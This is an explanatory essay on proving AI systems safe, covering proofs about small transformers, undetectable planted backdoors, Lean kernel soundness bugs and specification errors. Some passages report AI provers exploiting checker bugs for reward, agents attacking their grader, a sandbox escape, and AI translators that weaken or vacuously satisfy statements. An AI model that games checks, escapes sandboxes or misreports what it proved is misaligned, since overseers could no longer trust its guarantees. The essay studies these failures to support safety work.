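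Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average. A proof here guarantees a network's minimum accuracy. The first part shows that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the true accuracy. The second part records that calculation for one network, so the proof's length depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations.

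Trying every input takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues then studied the weights and found that the network gives larger numbers more attention (how strongly each input affects the result) and copies the number that gets the most. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

One of their proofs uses part of this explanation. It considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all such inputs that can be made from the numbers in a more varied input, it is also right on that input. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

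They also tested 100 variants of an even shorter proof that avoids checking all combinations of three numbers. The best of the main variants gave a guarantee of 70.2 per cent with about 2^21 operations. These proofs bound different parts of the network separately. If two parts depend on the same number, a proof can assume a different worst case for each, which is the mistake interval propagation made with x₂. A simple trick moves most of that dependence into one part before calculating the bounds. Without it, the guarantee fell to 34.9 per cent.

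Shorter proofs therefore gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that the explanation described more accurately.

A stronger prover might find better explanations, and follow-up work suggests that these can make a large difference. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation let them prove at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, three times faster than by trying every input.

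They also designed their verifier to remain valid when given a false explanation. It takes the network and an explanation, and reports a lower limit on the network's accuracy. A bad explanation only makes that limit lower. An untrusted AI could therefore supply explanations as safely as it can supply proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations obtained by any other method.

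However, a guarantee of accuracy is not a guarantee of safety, because a network that is right on 95 per cent of inputs could do something disastrous on the other 5 per cent. The method allows other measures of performance, but to use it to guarantee safety, people would first have to define precisely what counts as a disaster.

### Noise that nobody can explain

Gross and colleagues could not explain everything in the weights. In the part of the network that sets attention, one pattern was about 600 times stronger than the next. The rest was small and looked like random noise. Ignoring it hardly changes the network's behaviour, but a proof must establish how much harm it could do.

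Suppose an output includes 10,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1 in size. If all the signs agree, the sum is 100 in size. Without information about the signs, a proof can only guarantee that the sum is no larger than 100 in size. A tighter guarantee requires either adding up all 10,000 terms or giving a reason why they cancel. If the signs follow no pattern, any such reason may be at least as long as the list of terms. The errors may also change with the input, so a sum computed for one input may not hold for others.

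In a deep network, these worst cases compound. If each layer can at most double an error, after 20 layers the proof has to allow for an error about a million times as large. Gross and colleagues saw this even in their tiny networks, where the attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights. When they simplified each table separately, the limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the full tables, but the shorter proof was supposed to save that work. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up.

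More intelligence helps less here than it does with explanations. A brilliant prover can find a pattern that people missed, but only if the numbers contain one. It could still write a long proof, as Claude did for the 123 libraries, provided the proof's length does not grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Some later results are encouraging. Gross and colleagues had left out multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks found in many networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzes the MLPs in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Checking an MLP on every input takes time proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of weights. The researchers showed that the MLP approximates an integral, and used this to bound its error in time proportional to the number of weights, plus a small amount of time for each input.

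In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for automating that step by turning a crosscoder into a guarantee about the original network. A crosscoder is a second network trained to represent the original network's internal activity, across all layers, as a combination of features. The researchers tried the recipe on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They got useful bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model, because the errors were too large by the end of the network.

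Part of the error comes from features that interact inside the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for these interactions. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss in the quality of the description. This makes the network easier to analyse one feature at a time, though it has not yet produced a guarantee for a complete language model.

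### Networks built to resist inspection

The noise in these networks was an accident of training, and someone who wants to hide dangerous behaviour can hide it much more effectively. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect. The network performs well on ordinary inputs, but anyone with a secret key can change its answer by slightly altering an input.

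One version of their result applies to any classifier, as long as the buyer can only run it on chosen inputs. Another applies even if the buyer can see all the weights and training data, but only for certain simple training methods. Both versions depend on cryptographic assumptions. An efficient test that could detect the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

An efficient prover given a finished network must therefore fail on nearly all honest networks of the affected kind, even if they are perfectly robust. Suppose it could prove, for more than a few of them, that small changes to an input never alter the answer. It would still fail on backdoored networks, because there the statement is false. Its successes and failures would then help distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

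The earlier impossibility results concerned contrived programs, which overseers could refuse to run. In this result, good networks cannot be certified because well-hidden bad networks resemble them. The result does not show that every network trained in the usual way has this problem. Cruder backdoors may leave traces, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* presents early evidence of unusual interactions in "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

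The argument would not apply to a prover that could break the cryptographic assumption, so great mathematical ability might help. Even without such a breakthrough, an honest trainer may know things about how the network was made that are hard to recover from the weights, and could use them to produce a proof. As with proof-carrying code, the producer would have to supply the proof. The buyer could also change the network before using it. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it, if the correct answers follow certain regular patterns.

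### Replacing the network with ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose deploying ordinary programs with proofs instead of neural networks, which would avoid the need to prove anything about the networks. They argue that neural networks learn well because small changes to the weights change the output smoothly, so training can improve them step by step. Networks no longer need this advantage after training, so someone could then rewrite what the network has learned as a program.

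They suggest two ways to do this. A language model could write the program itself, but they worry that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to express everything it knows as code, and by then it could be too late. Alternatively, another AI could study the inside of the trained network and translate it into a program. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues built an automatic system that does this for small networks. It produced working Python programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to solve.

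An advantage of this approach over proving things about the network is that the new program doesn't have to match the network exactly, because the proof concerns only the program. If the unexplained remainder in the weights is noise, the translator can discard it. A hidden backdoor also does no harm if the translation leaves it out, or if the program's specification forbids its effects.

The main uncertainty is whether the remainder is noise. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the translated programs to perform as well as the networks. A program for finding the largest of four numbers is much shorter than the network that learned the task, but recognising a face or translating a novel may depend on millions of small facts and exceptions. Current descriptions of networks lose a lot. In the story-writing model, replacing a layer's activity with the crosscoder's description preserved over 90 per cent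 of the layer's contribution in the first layer but only 13 per cent in the last. A translator could keep everything by copying all the weights into the program, but then the program would be as hard to verify as the network. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code can compete with machine learning on the tasks that machine learning does best.

### Arguments weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded and which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, keeps the network and gives up on strict proof. Its researchers look for heuristic arguments, which are estimates of how a network behaves and can be wrong. They treat quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection between them. For the 10,000 errors, they would presume that the signs are unrelated and estimate a sum of about 1. If someone then showed that the signs tend to agree,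 they would raise the estimate.

Heuristic arguments deal directly with structureless noise, and Gross and colleagues suggest them as a way forward. A proof has to rule out the worst coincidence, while a heuristic argument lets us assume there is none until we have a reason to think otherwise. That assumption can be reasonable for noise left over from training, but it is much riskier when an adversary may have arranged the coincidence, as with a planted backdoor.

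ARC's approach also needs unusual behaviour to have an explanation that someone can find. In 2025 ARC proposed a conjecture about this for a simple kind of circuit and a property that random circuits almost never have. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a fairly short explanation that a fast program will accept, but the program will accept no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. Unlike a sound proof checker, the program may occasionally accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property.

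Practical results are modest so far. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate the probability of small language models producing outputs so rare that ordinary sampling would miss them. A method that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did better than ordinary sampling, but worse than sampling that concentrated on the inputs most likely to produce the rare output.

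Even if a short explanation exists, finding it in a finished network may be as hard as finding a well-hidden backdoor. ARC therefore hopes to build up the explanation during training. A developer might then be able to deliver a network with an explanation of its behaviour, but a buyer who receives only the weights might never be able to reconstruct that explanation.

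## Checking a proof that no person can read

At one line per second, day and night, a person would need five months to read Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and almost six years to read the proofs about the 123 libraries. A safety proof for a large AI system could easily be longer. Nobody will read it, so people can rely on it only as much as they can rely on the checker.

### How a kernel gets through millions of lines

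Lean's kernel checks a proof one definition or theorem at a time. Once it has accepted a theorem, later proofs can cite that theorem by name.

In Lean, each proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. For example, a proof of "if the valve is open, then the heater is off" is a function *f* that takes any proof *a* that the valve is open and returns a proof *f*(*a*) that the heater is off. To check *f*(*a*), the kernel looks up the type of *f*, works out the type of *a*, and confirms that *f* accepts inputs of that type. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes the core of the language with six forms of expression, one of which is applying a function to an input. A long proof contains an enormous number of these steps, but each is small. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of Lean checkers, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all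 of Mathlib, and the fastest alternative needs 63 seconds.

Comparing expressions is harder. A step may require a proof about 4 and receive a proof about 2 + 2, so the kernel has to calculate to confirm that they are the same. It also has to check the definitions of new data types, because a badly formed definition can introduce a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

Checkers can be much simpler than Lean's. Tegmark and Omohundro's Metamath checker needs only 300 lines because Metamath has essentially one rule. Each step cites an earlier statement and replaces its variables with expressions, and the checker confirms that the result matches symbol for symbol. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* compares a 362-line checker for another simple proof format with a Lean checker of over 5,000 lines. Proofs for these simpler checkers are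 longer, because the prover has to write out calculations that Lean's kernel would do by itself.

*A self-verifying theorem prover* (Davis, 2009) describes a proof checker with 11 levels. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Each higher level accepts some larger steps, which make proofs shorter, and Level 11 resembles a practical theorem prover. Proofs establish that the higher levels can be trusted, so people only have to examine the first.

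### Consistency is enough for "never" but not for "eventually"

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a statement follows from the theory. Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's theory, as it then stood, is consistent if one accepts ZFC and certain infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, that are too large for ZFC to prove they exist. People can reasonably doubt that such sets exist, but for safety properties this doubt doesn't matter as long as the theory is consistent. As Kang and Kim explain, any violation would be a finite run, and the theory could prove that this run occurs, which would contradict its own safety proof.

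A consistent theory can still prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. Adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent theory T produces a new theory that is also consistent, because otherwise T could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The new theory proves that a program searching T's proofs for a contradiction will eventually find one and stop, although it never will. No finite run exposes the error, because the program could always stop later.

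Overseers can often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. To trust a proof that "the alarm will eventually sound after a leak", they need a theory that proves only true statements of this kind. "The alarm sounds within ten seconds of a leak" is a safety property, since ten seconds without an alarm after a leak would refute it, so they can trust a proof of it as long as the theory is consistent.

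None of this helps if the kernel has a bug and accepts arguments that the theory doesn't allow.

### Lean's failures in 2026

Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. To make the kernel faster for Lean 4, the developers added large-number arithmetic, a more general kind of data type, and a direct way to extract the parts of a data structure. Each addition led to trouble in the summer of 2026.

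The best-known failure concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI help, and the kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check part of certain data-type definitions. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

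The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. That version checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked extracted parts of data structures. The disproof used an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

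More bugs followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further ways to derive a contradiction, all of which OpenAI's internal models had found:

| Fault in Lean | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| The answer to whether two expressions are equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| A test for whether an expression is a proposition answered "no" when it should have reported an error | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
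| A counter used in managing memory could overflow and corrupt data | Nanoda was unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The last fault was in GMP, the arithmetic library that Lean uses, rather than in the logic. Lean's developers found that older versions of GMP had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that official releases now use a newer version, and that kernels that do not depend on GMP would catch such errors.

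The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem while testing an AI code-review tool. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. When given an extremely large position, its logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. A proof that used both results could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

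Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code only by adding an axiom that the code is right, so this was not a kernel bug. The axiom appears when a user lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a careful recipient would have noticed it.

### Why a strong prover is a harder test

People had learned little about these bugs from mathematicians' years of using Lean. Mathematicians usually want to know whether a theorem is true, and they write proofs through Lean's ordinary interface, which catches many malformed expressions before they reach the kernel. Triggering the Collatz bug and the three later ones required deliberately constructed input that ordinary work would not produce.

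Training can push an AI towards this kind of input. Suppose developers reward a prover whenever the checker accepts its proof, and some of the statements they give it are false. If the theory proves only true statements of this kind, the false ones have no valid proofs. Any submission the checker accepts for them therefore exploits a bug, and rewarding it makes similar attempts more likely. The same can happen with a true statement if a proof is harder to find than a bug.

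A fault that affects one in a trillion random inputs may never matter to people who do not look for it, but it could matter a great deal when a system searches for accepted proofs by any means. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), which preserves discussions among Lean users, Jason Rute was already more worried about proofs from AI trained with reinforcement learning, "where there may be subtle hacks in the proof". Kang and Kim recount that in the July 2026 incident, the agents attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else.

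Defenders can use the same ability. After the Collatz bug, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel. It found several more mistakes, which the developers fixed. Defenders can also run old proofs through the repaired kernel to expose any that relied on a known bug. But a safety proof may be rechecked only after the system has been running for months.

### Checking in isolation and with several kernels

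A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is building the proof. One precaution is therefore to keep the prover's code away from the final check. Lean's tool for this, called comparator, works in several steps:

1. The recipient writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an environment meant to stop the code from affecting anything outside.
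3. It exports the finished proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, a fresh copy of the kernel checks that data, and comparator confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted file.

This isolation defeats many attacks. An earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that comparator was not affected. But the Collatz bug was in the kernel's handling of the proof data, so isolation did not stop it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two of the five definite soundness problems fixed in the August release as also affecting comparator.

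The sandbox also has to work. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists this assumption for comparator. It also lists the assumption that the recipient has not already compiled the suspicious files, because compiling them could have altered the trusted statement. Strong AI agents can find ways out of sandboxes, as the July escape from OpenAI's test environment showed.

Comparator can also run nanoda, in which case a false proof has to get past both kernels. This makes an attack harder, but nobody can calculate how much harder by multiplying the kernels' error rates. Two checkers that each missed one false proof in a thousand would both miss one in a million if their mistakes were independent. But programmers often copy ideas or code from each other, and nanoda shared the faulty proposition test with Lean's kernel. The prover can also look for a false proof that exploits a bug in each kernel,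 as the Collatz disproof did, instead of submitting false proofs at random.

By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 kernels, some of them variants of one another, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. It tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen rejected all 97, nine accepted at least one, and the other twelve crashed, ran out of time or declined to judge some of them. The tests mostly use known tricks, so a kernel that rejects all 97 could still accept an invalid proof that uses a new one.

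### Proving that the kernel is correct

Kang and Kim point out that the claim "this kernel accepts only valid proofs" is itself a safety property of a program. One can therefore try to prove it, and a kernel is much smaller than most programs.

Carneiro's lean4lean is a Lean kernel written in Lean, so Lean can be used to prove things about it. It checks Mathlib about 30 per cent more slowly than the official kernel. Carneiro wrote a formal description of Lean's theory and proved that the main part of the type checker follows it, given a fixed collection of earlier definitions.

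One of these proofs failed because the kernel had a bug. The kernel tracked the variables in an expression with a number stored in 20 bits, which overflowed if the expression was nested deeply enough. Lean signalled an error but continued with the value 0, as though the expression contained no variables. Carneiro could use this to derive a false equality. Testers would probably never have tried an expression nested so deeply.

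However, the work does not yet cover user-defined data types, direct extraction of their parts, or the step that adds a new definition or theorem to the collection. The Collatz bug was in the handling of user-defined data types. Lean4lean had the same bug because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's method for handling them. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed it. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares other bugs with the official kernel.

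A finished proof that Lean's kernel has no bugs would still depend on the program that checks it. If that program is the kernel itself, a bug could make it accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. Checking the proof with a different system, preferably a very small one, greatly reduces this risk. Even then, the proof would show only that the kernel follows Lean's theory, not that the theory is consistent.

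Other proof assistants have similar projects. MetaRocq is a verified checker for Rocq, although it cannot yet handle Rocq's whole standard library. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic. A prover that can handle 123 software libraries could presumably help finish these projects, since they require a lot of routine proof about a small program.

### Questioning a stronger prover

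All these methods require the prover to write the proof down. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier instead asks a stronger prover a series of unpredictable questions, and will almost certainly detect a false claim from the answers.

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) gives the example of a verifier who cannot tell red from green. A prover claims that two wallets have different colours. The verifier hides them, secretly decides whether to swap them, and asks the prover which is which. If the wallets look the same to the prover too, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the chance of getting 20 in a row right is less than one in a million. A prover who does so gives the verifier strong evidence that the colours differ, even though the verifier still cannot tell them apart.

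A similar method can check that none of the 2^*n* possible inputs to a small circuit causes a bad event. The verifier first turns the circuit into a polynomial that equals 1 on bad inputs and 0 on good ones. The prover then claims that the polynomial's values over all inputs sum to 0.

Suppose there are two input bits, *x* and *y*, and the bad event occurs only when both are 1. The polynomial is *xy*, and the true sum is 1. A dishonest prover claims that it is 0. All calculations use remainders after division by 101:

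1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is *x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. So the prover sends a false formula whose values add up to 0, such as the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number *r* from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for *x*. The false formula gives 0 and the true one gives *r*, so they agree only if *r* happens to be 0. Otherwise, the prover now has to defend another false claim, that the sum of *ry* over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 is 0.
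3. The prover sends a formula in *y*, which must again be false. The verifier picks a second random number, calculates the original polynomial at the two random values, and compares the results.

In each round, the false formula can agree with the true one for at most one of the 101 possible random values, so the false claim passes with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. Replacing 101 with a much larger prime makes this probability negligible. For *n* input bits, the verifier needs only *n* rounds, even though the honest prover may have to add up 2^*n* terms.

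Interactive proofs can give overseers some guarantees that probably have no short written proof. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that they cover every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But the prover may need an impractical amount of time, and it must not be able to predict the verifier's questions. A recording of the conversation is weak evidence for a third party, who cannot tell whether the verifier's choices were random.

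Carlson proposes using interactive proofs between people and the first general AI, and then between each generation and its more powerful successor. The mathematics allows a weaker party to check a much stronger one, but the difficulty is turning "this AI is safe" into a claim that such a method can check. Carlson acknowledges that the field lacks a precise definition of safety. The wallet example works because the two parties have agreed on a narrow question.

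Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum applied the idea to trained networks in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a verifier that the answer is right. The researchers trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both.

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21. Along with this answer, the model supplies two integers, −2 and 5, as evidence. The verifier checks that 21 divides both inputs and that (−2 × 252) + (5 × 105) = 21. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 must also divide the left-hand side of this equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. In this case the model sends a single message, and the verifier cannot accept a wrong answer.

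An ordinary transformer gave the right answer almost every time but couldn't prove it. After training on examples of successful proofs, the model proved its answer for 60 per cent of inputs. Further training with rewards from the verifier raised this to 78 per cent, while training on proofs that included the intermediate steps reached 96 per cent. In the remaining cases the model failed to produce a proof, and the verifier would have rejected any wrong answer. This guarantees each accepted answer without anyone having to understand the network. The method requires a verifier for the task, however, and few tasks have one this simple.

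### Correct but not understood

Some mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands is missing something essential. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but considers this belief "basically an appeal to authority". On this view, a mathematician knows that a theorem is true only after trying and failing to doubt it. Friedman adds that this habit of doubting sharpens a mathematician's intuition, which a certificate cannot do.

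This is a persuasive account of what mathematicians want. For safety, the obvious reply is that the valve stays closed at high pressure whether or not anyone can explain why. Dalrymple and colleagues take this position when they accept machine-checked proofs too long for people to read. A safety engineer who insisted on understanding every proof would have to give up most of the guarantees a strong prover could offer.

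Other people can also check a certificate with their own software, which they can't do with an expert's word, but this may be difficult in practice. Xena reports that a first attempt to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof ran out of memory, and that the compilation succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Overseers who have to borrow the AI developer's computer are relying on the developer as well as the proof. To check the proof independently, they would need a powerful enough computer of their own, or a proof short enough for the computers they have.

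Understanding has practical uses too. An engineer who knows why the tank's invariant works can see that a new heater might break it, while someone with only a certificate needs a new proof after every change. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argued in a mailing-list exchange with Makarius Wenzel that proofs people can read complement kernels and separate checkers, because a reader can inspect a particular proof directly.

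People's expectations can also help catch errors that a checker misses. A sudden disproof of the Collatz conjecture would make mathematicians suspicious, so they would look for the mistake. Developers who hope their new AI system is safe might not look nearly as hard for the mistake in a false proof that it is. No one has to understand the proof for the system to be safe, but if no one does, overseers need several good checkers and a reason to keep looking for flaws in them.

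## Whether the theorem says what people mean by safe

Even with a perfect checker, a prover can validly prove something other than what people wanted. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a Lean proof was more likely to go wrong this way than through a kernel bug. A checker works only from the formal statement and its definitions, so it cannot check whether they match what people meant. The problem is easiest to study in mathematics, where people mostly agree on what a statement is supposed to mean.

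### Mathematical statements that went wrong

Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Yet it looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

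The original mistake would probably do little damage, because a false statement has no valid proof and a prover would soon report the counterexample. But suppose the person fixing it reversed the inequality and required a, b and c to be less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A failed proof tends to reveal that a statement is too strong, but making a statement too weak only makes it easier to prove, so that error can go unnoticed.

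This difference matters for Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of them define the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit no general pattern. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom Math's system proved it. That is reasonable, because the theorem claims that a list of groups is complete. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably lack a real group, and the theorem would be false. The proof would not reveal a definition of "simple" that was too narrow, since the list would then have fewer groups to cover. But that definition is in Mathlib, which experts review.

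A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions in addition to Mathlib. For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 formalized results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Someone who heard only that the papers "come with Lean code" could easily overestimate what had been proved.

The worst case so far came from Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. Meta had reported formalizing 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib.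 Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether solutions of these equations can "blow up", meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast somewhere. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can, and published a paper in English and a Lean proof.

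Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof is not a translation of the paper and so does not verify it. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. The paper and the Lean code also bound the effect of pressure by different amounts, using different methods.

In a much simpler example of how this can happen, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the original argument was wrong. A system that revises its translation until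 Lean accepts it has a strong incentive to repair mistakes this way.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI does not appear to have replied. It could respond that it described the code as formalizing the paper's results, and that Lean did check the main result. Mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have good reason to check its argument. The mismatch between the proof and its explanation matters much less for safety, because overseers can accept any valid proof of the right statement, even if the accompanying explanation is unrelated. They would be misled only if they relied on the explanation, for example to predict which changes to the system would invalidate the proof.

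The problem itself offers a better warning for overseers. Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement in 2000, and one of its options allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a very specific, contrived force. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind the problem without a force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to it. According to the mathematician Luis Silvestre, OpenAI has solved the prize problem, but the more important question about the equations remains open.

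Not everyone thinks this was the wrong problem. Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the version with a force for years, notes that all known fluids are subject to one, and Fefferman included the force deliberately. Still, the statement was short, a leading expert wrote it, and specialists had 26 years to study it. A strong prover met its exact terms without answering the question most specialists cared about. Specifications for AI systems will usually be longer, and people will have had less time to think about them.

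### Values that appear from nowhere

Some mistranslations are hard for even a careful reader to notice, because the mistake is in a library definition. Lean's functions have to return something for every input, so its libraries supply default values where ordinary mathematics would leave a result undefined. For instance, the function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty.

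Bastounis and colleagues use this to construct a mistranslation. They define *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation x + y = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *n* exists, because x = *n* and y = 0 is always a solution, so a textbook calculation using *n* would be meaningless. Yet a natural-looking Lean translation sets *n* to 0, and Lean accepts the calculations that follow.

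The same thing could happen in a safety specification. Suppose the tank's designers require the average of the last minute's pressure readings to stay below a limit. If the sensor fails and sends no readings, the average is 0 divided by 0. Lean defines division by zero as 0, which is below the limit, so the specification would count a tank with a failed sensor as safe.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always determine whether a phrase like "the smallest number such that" refers to anything, even if it could solve the halting problem. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Like the earlier undecidability theorems, this result concerns the worst case. A careful translator can avoid this problem by leaving the phrase untranslated or by writing "assuming that such a number exists" into the theorem, where a reader will notice it.

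### Software proofs that guarantee too little

A theorem that holds only because nothing meets its conditions is vacuous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark for systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One system translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. The researchers found similar silent corrections in every specially trained translator they tested, and the problem was worst in those best at translating correct statements.

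In software, a vacuous proof might assume that an input is both shorter than 10 characters and longer than 20. No input can be both, so the program could do anything and still be certified.

A specification can also apply to every input but leave out the property that matters. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to find such gaps, since weakening a statement is often easier than fixing a bug.

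The formal description of the program can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, models from several companies scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program. A translator that follows fixed rules and has been proved correct would avoid this problem.

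Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the evidence they cite comes mostly from other groups. In one study, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the originals. Before a prover can start on something as ordinary as a queue shared by several processes, engineers have to decide whether they care about memory errors, the order of items or the risk of processes blocking each other, and what happens when memory runs out.

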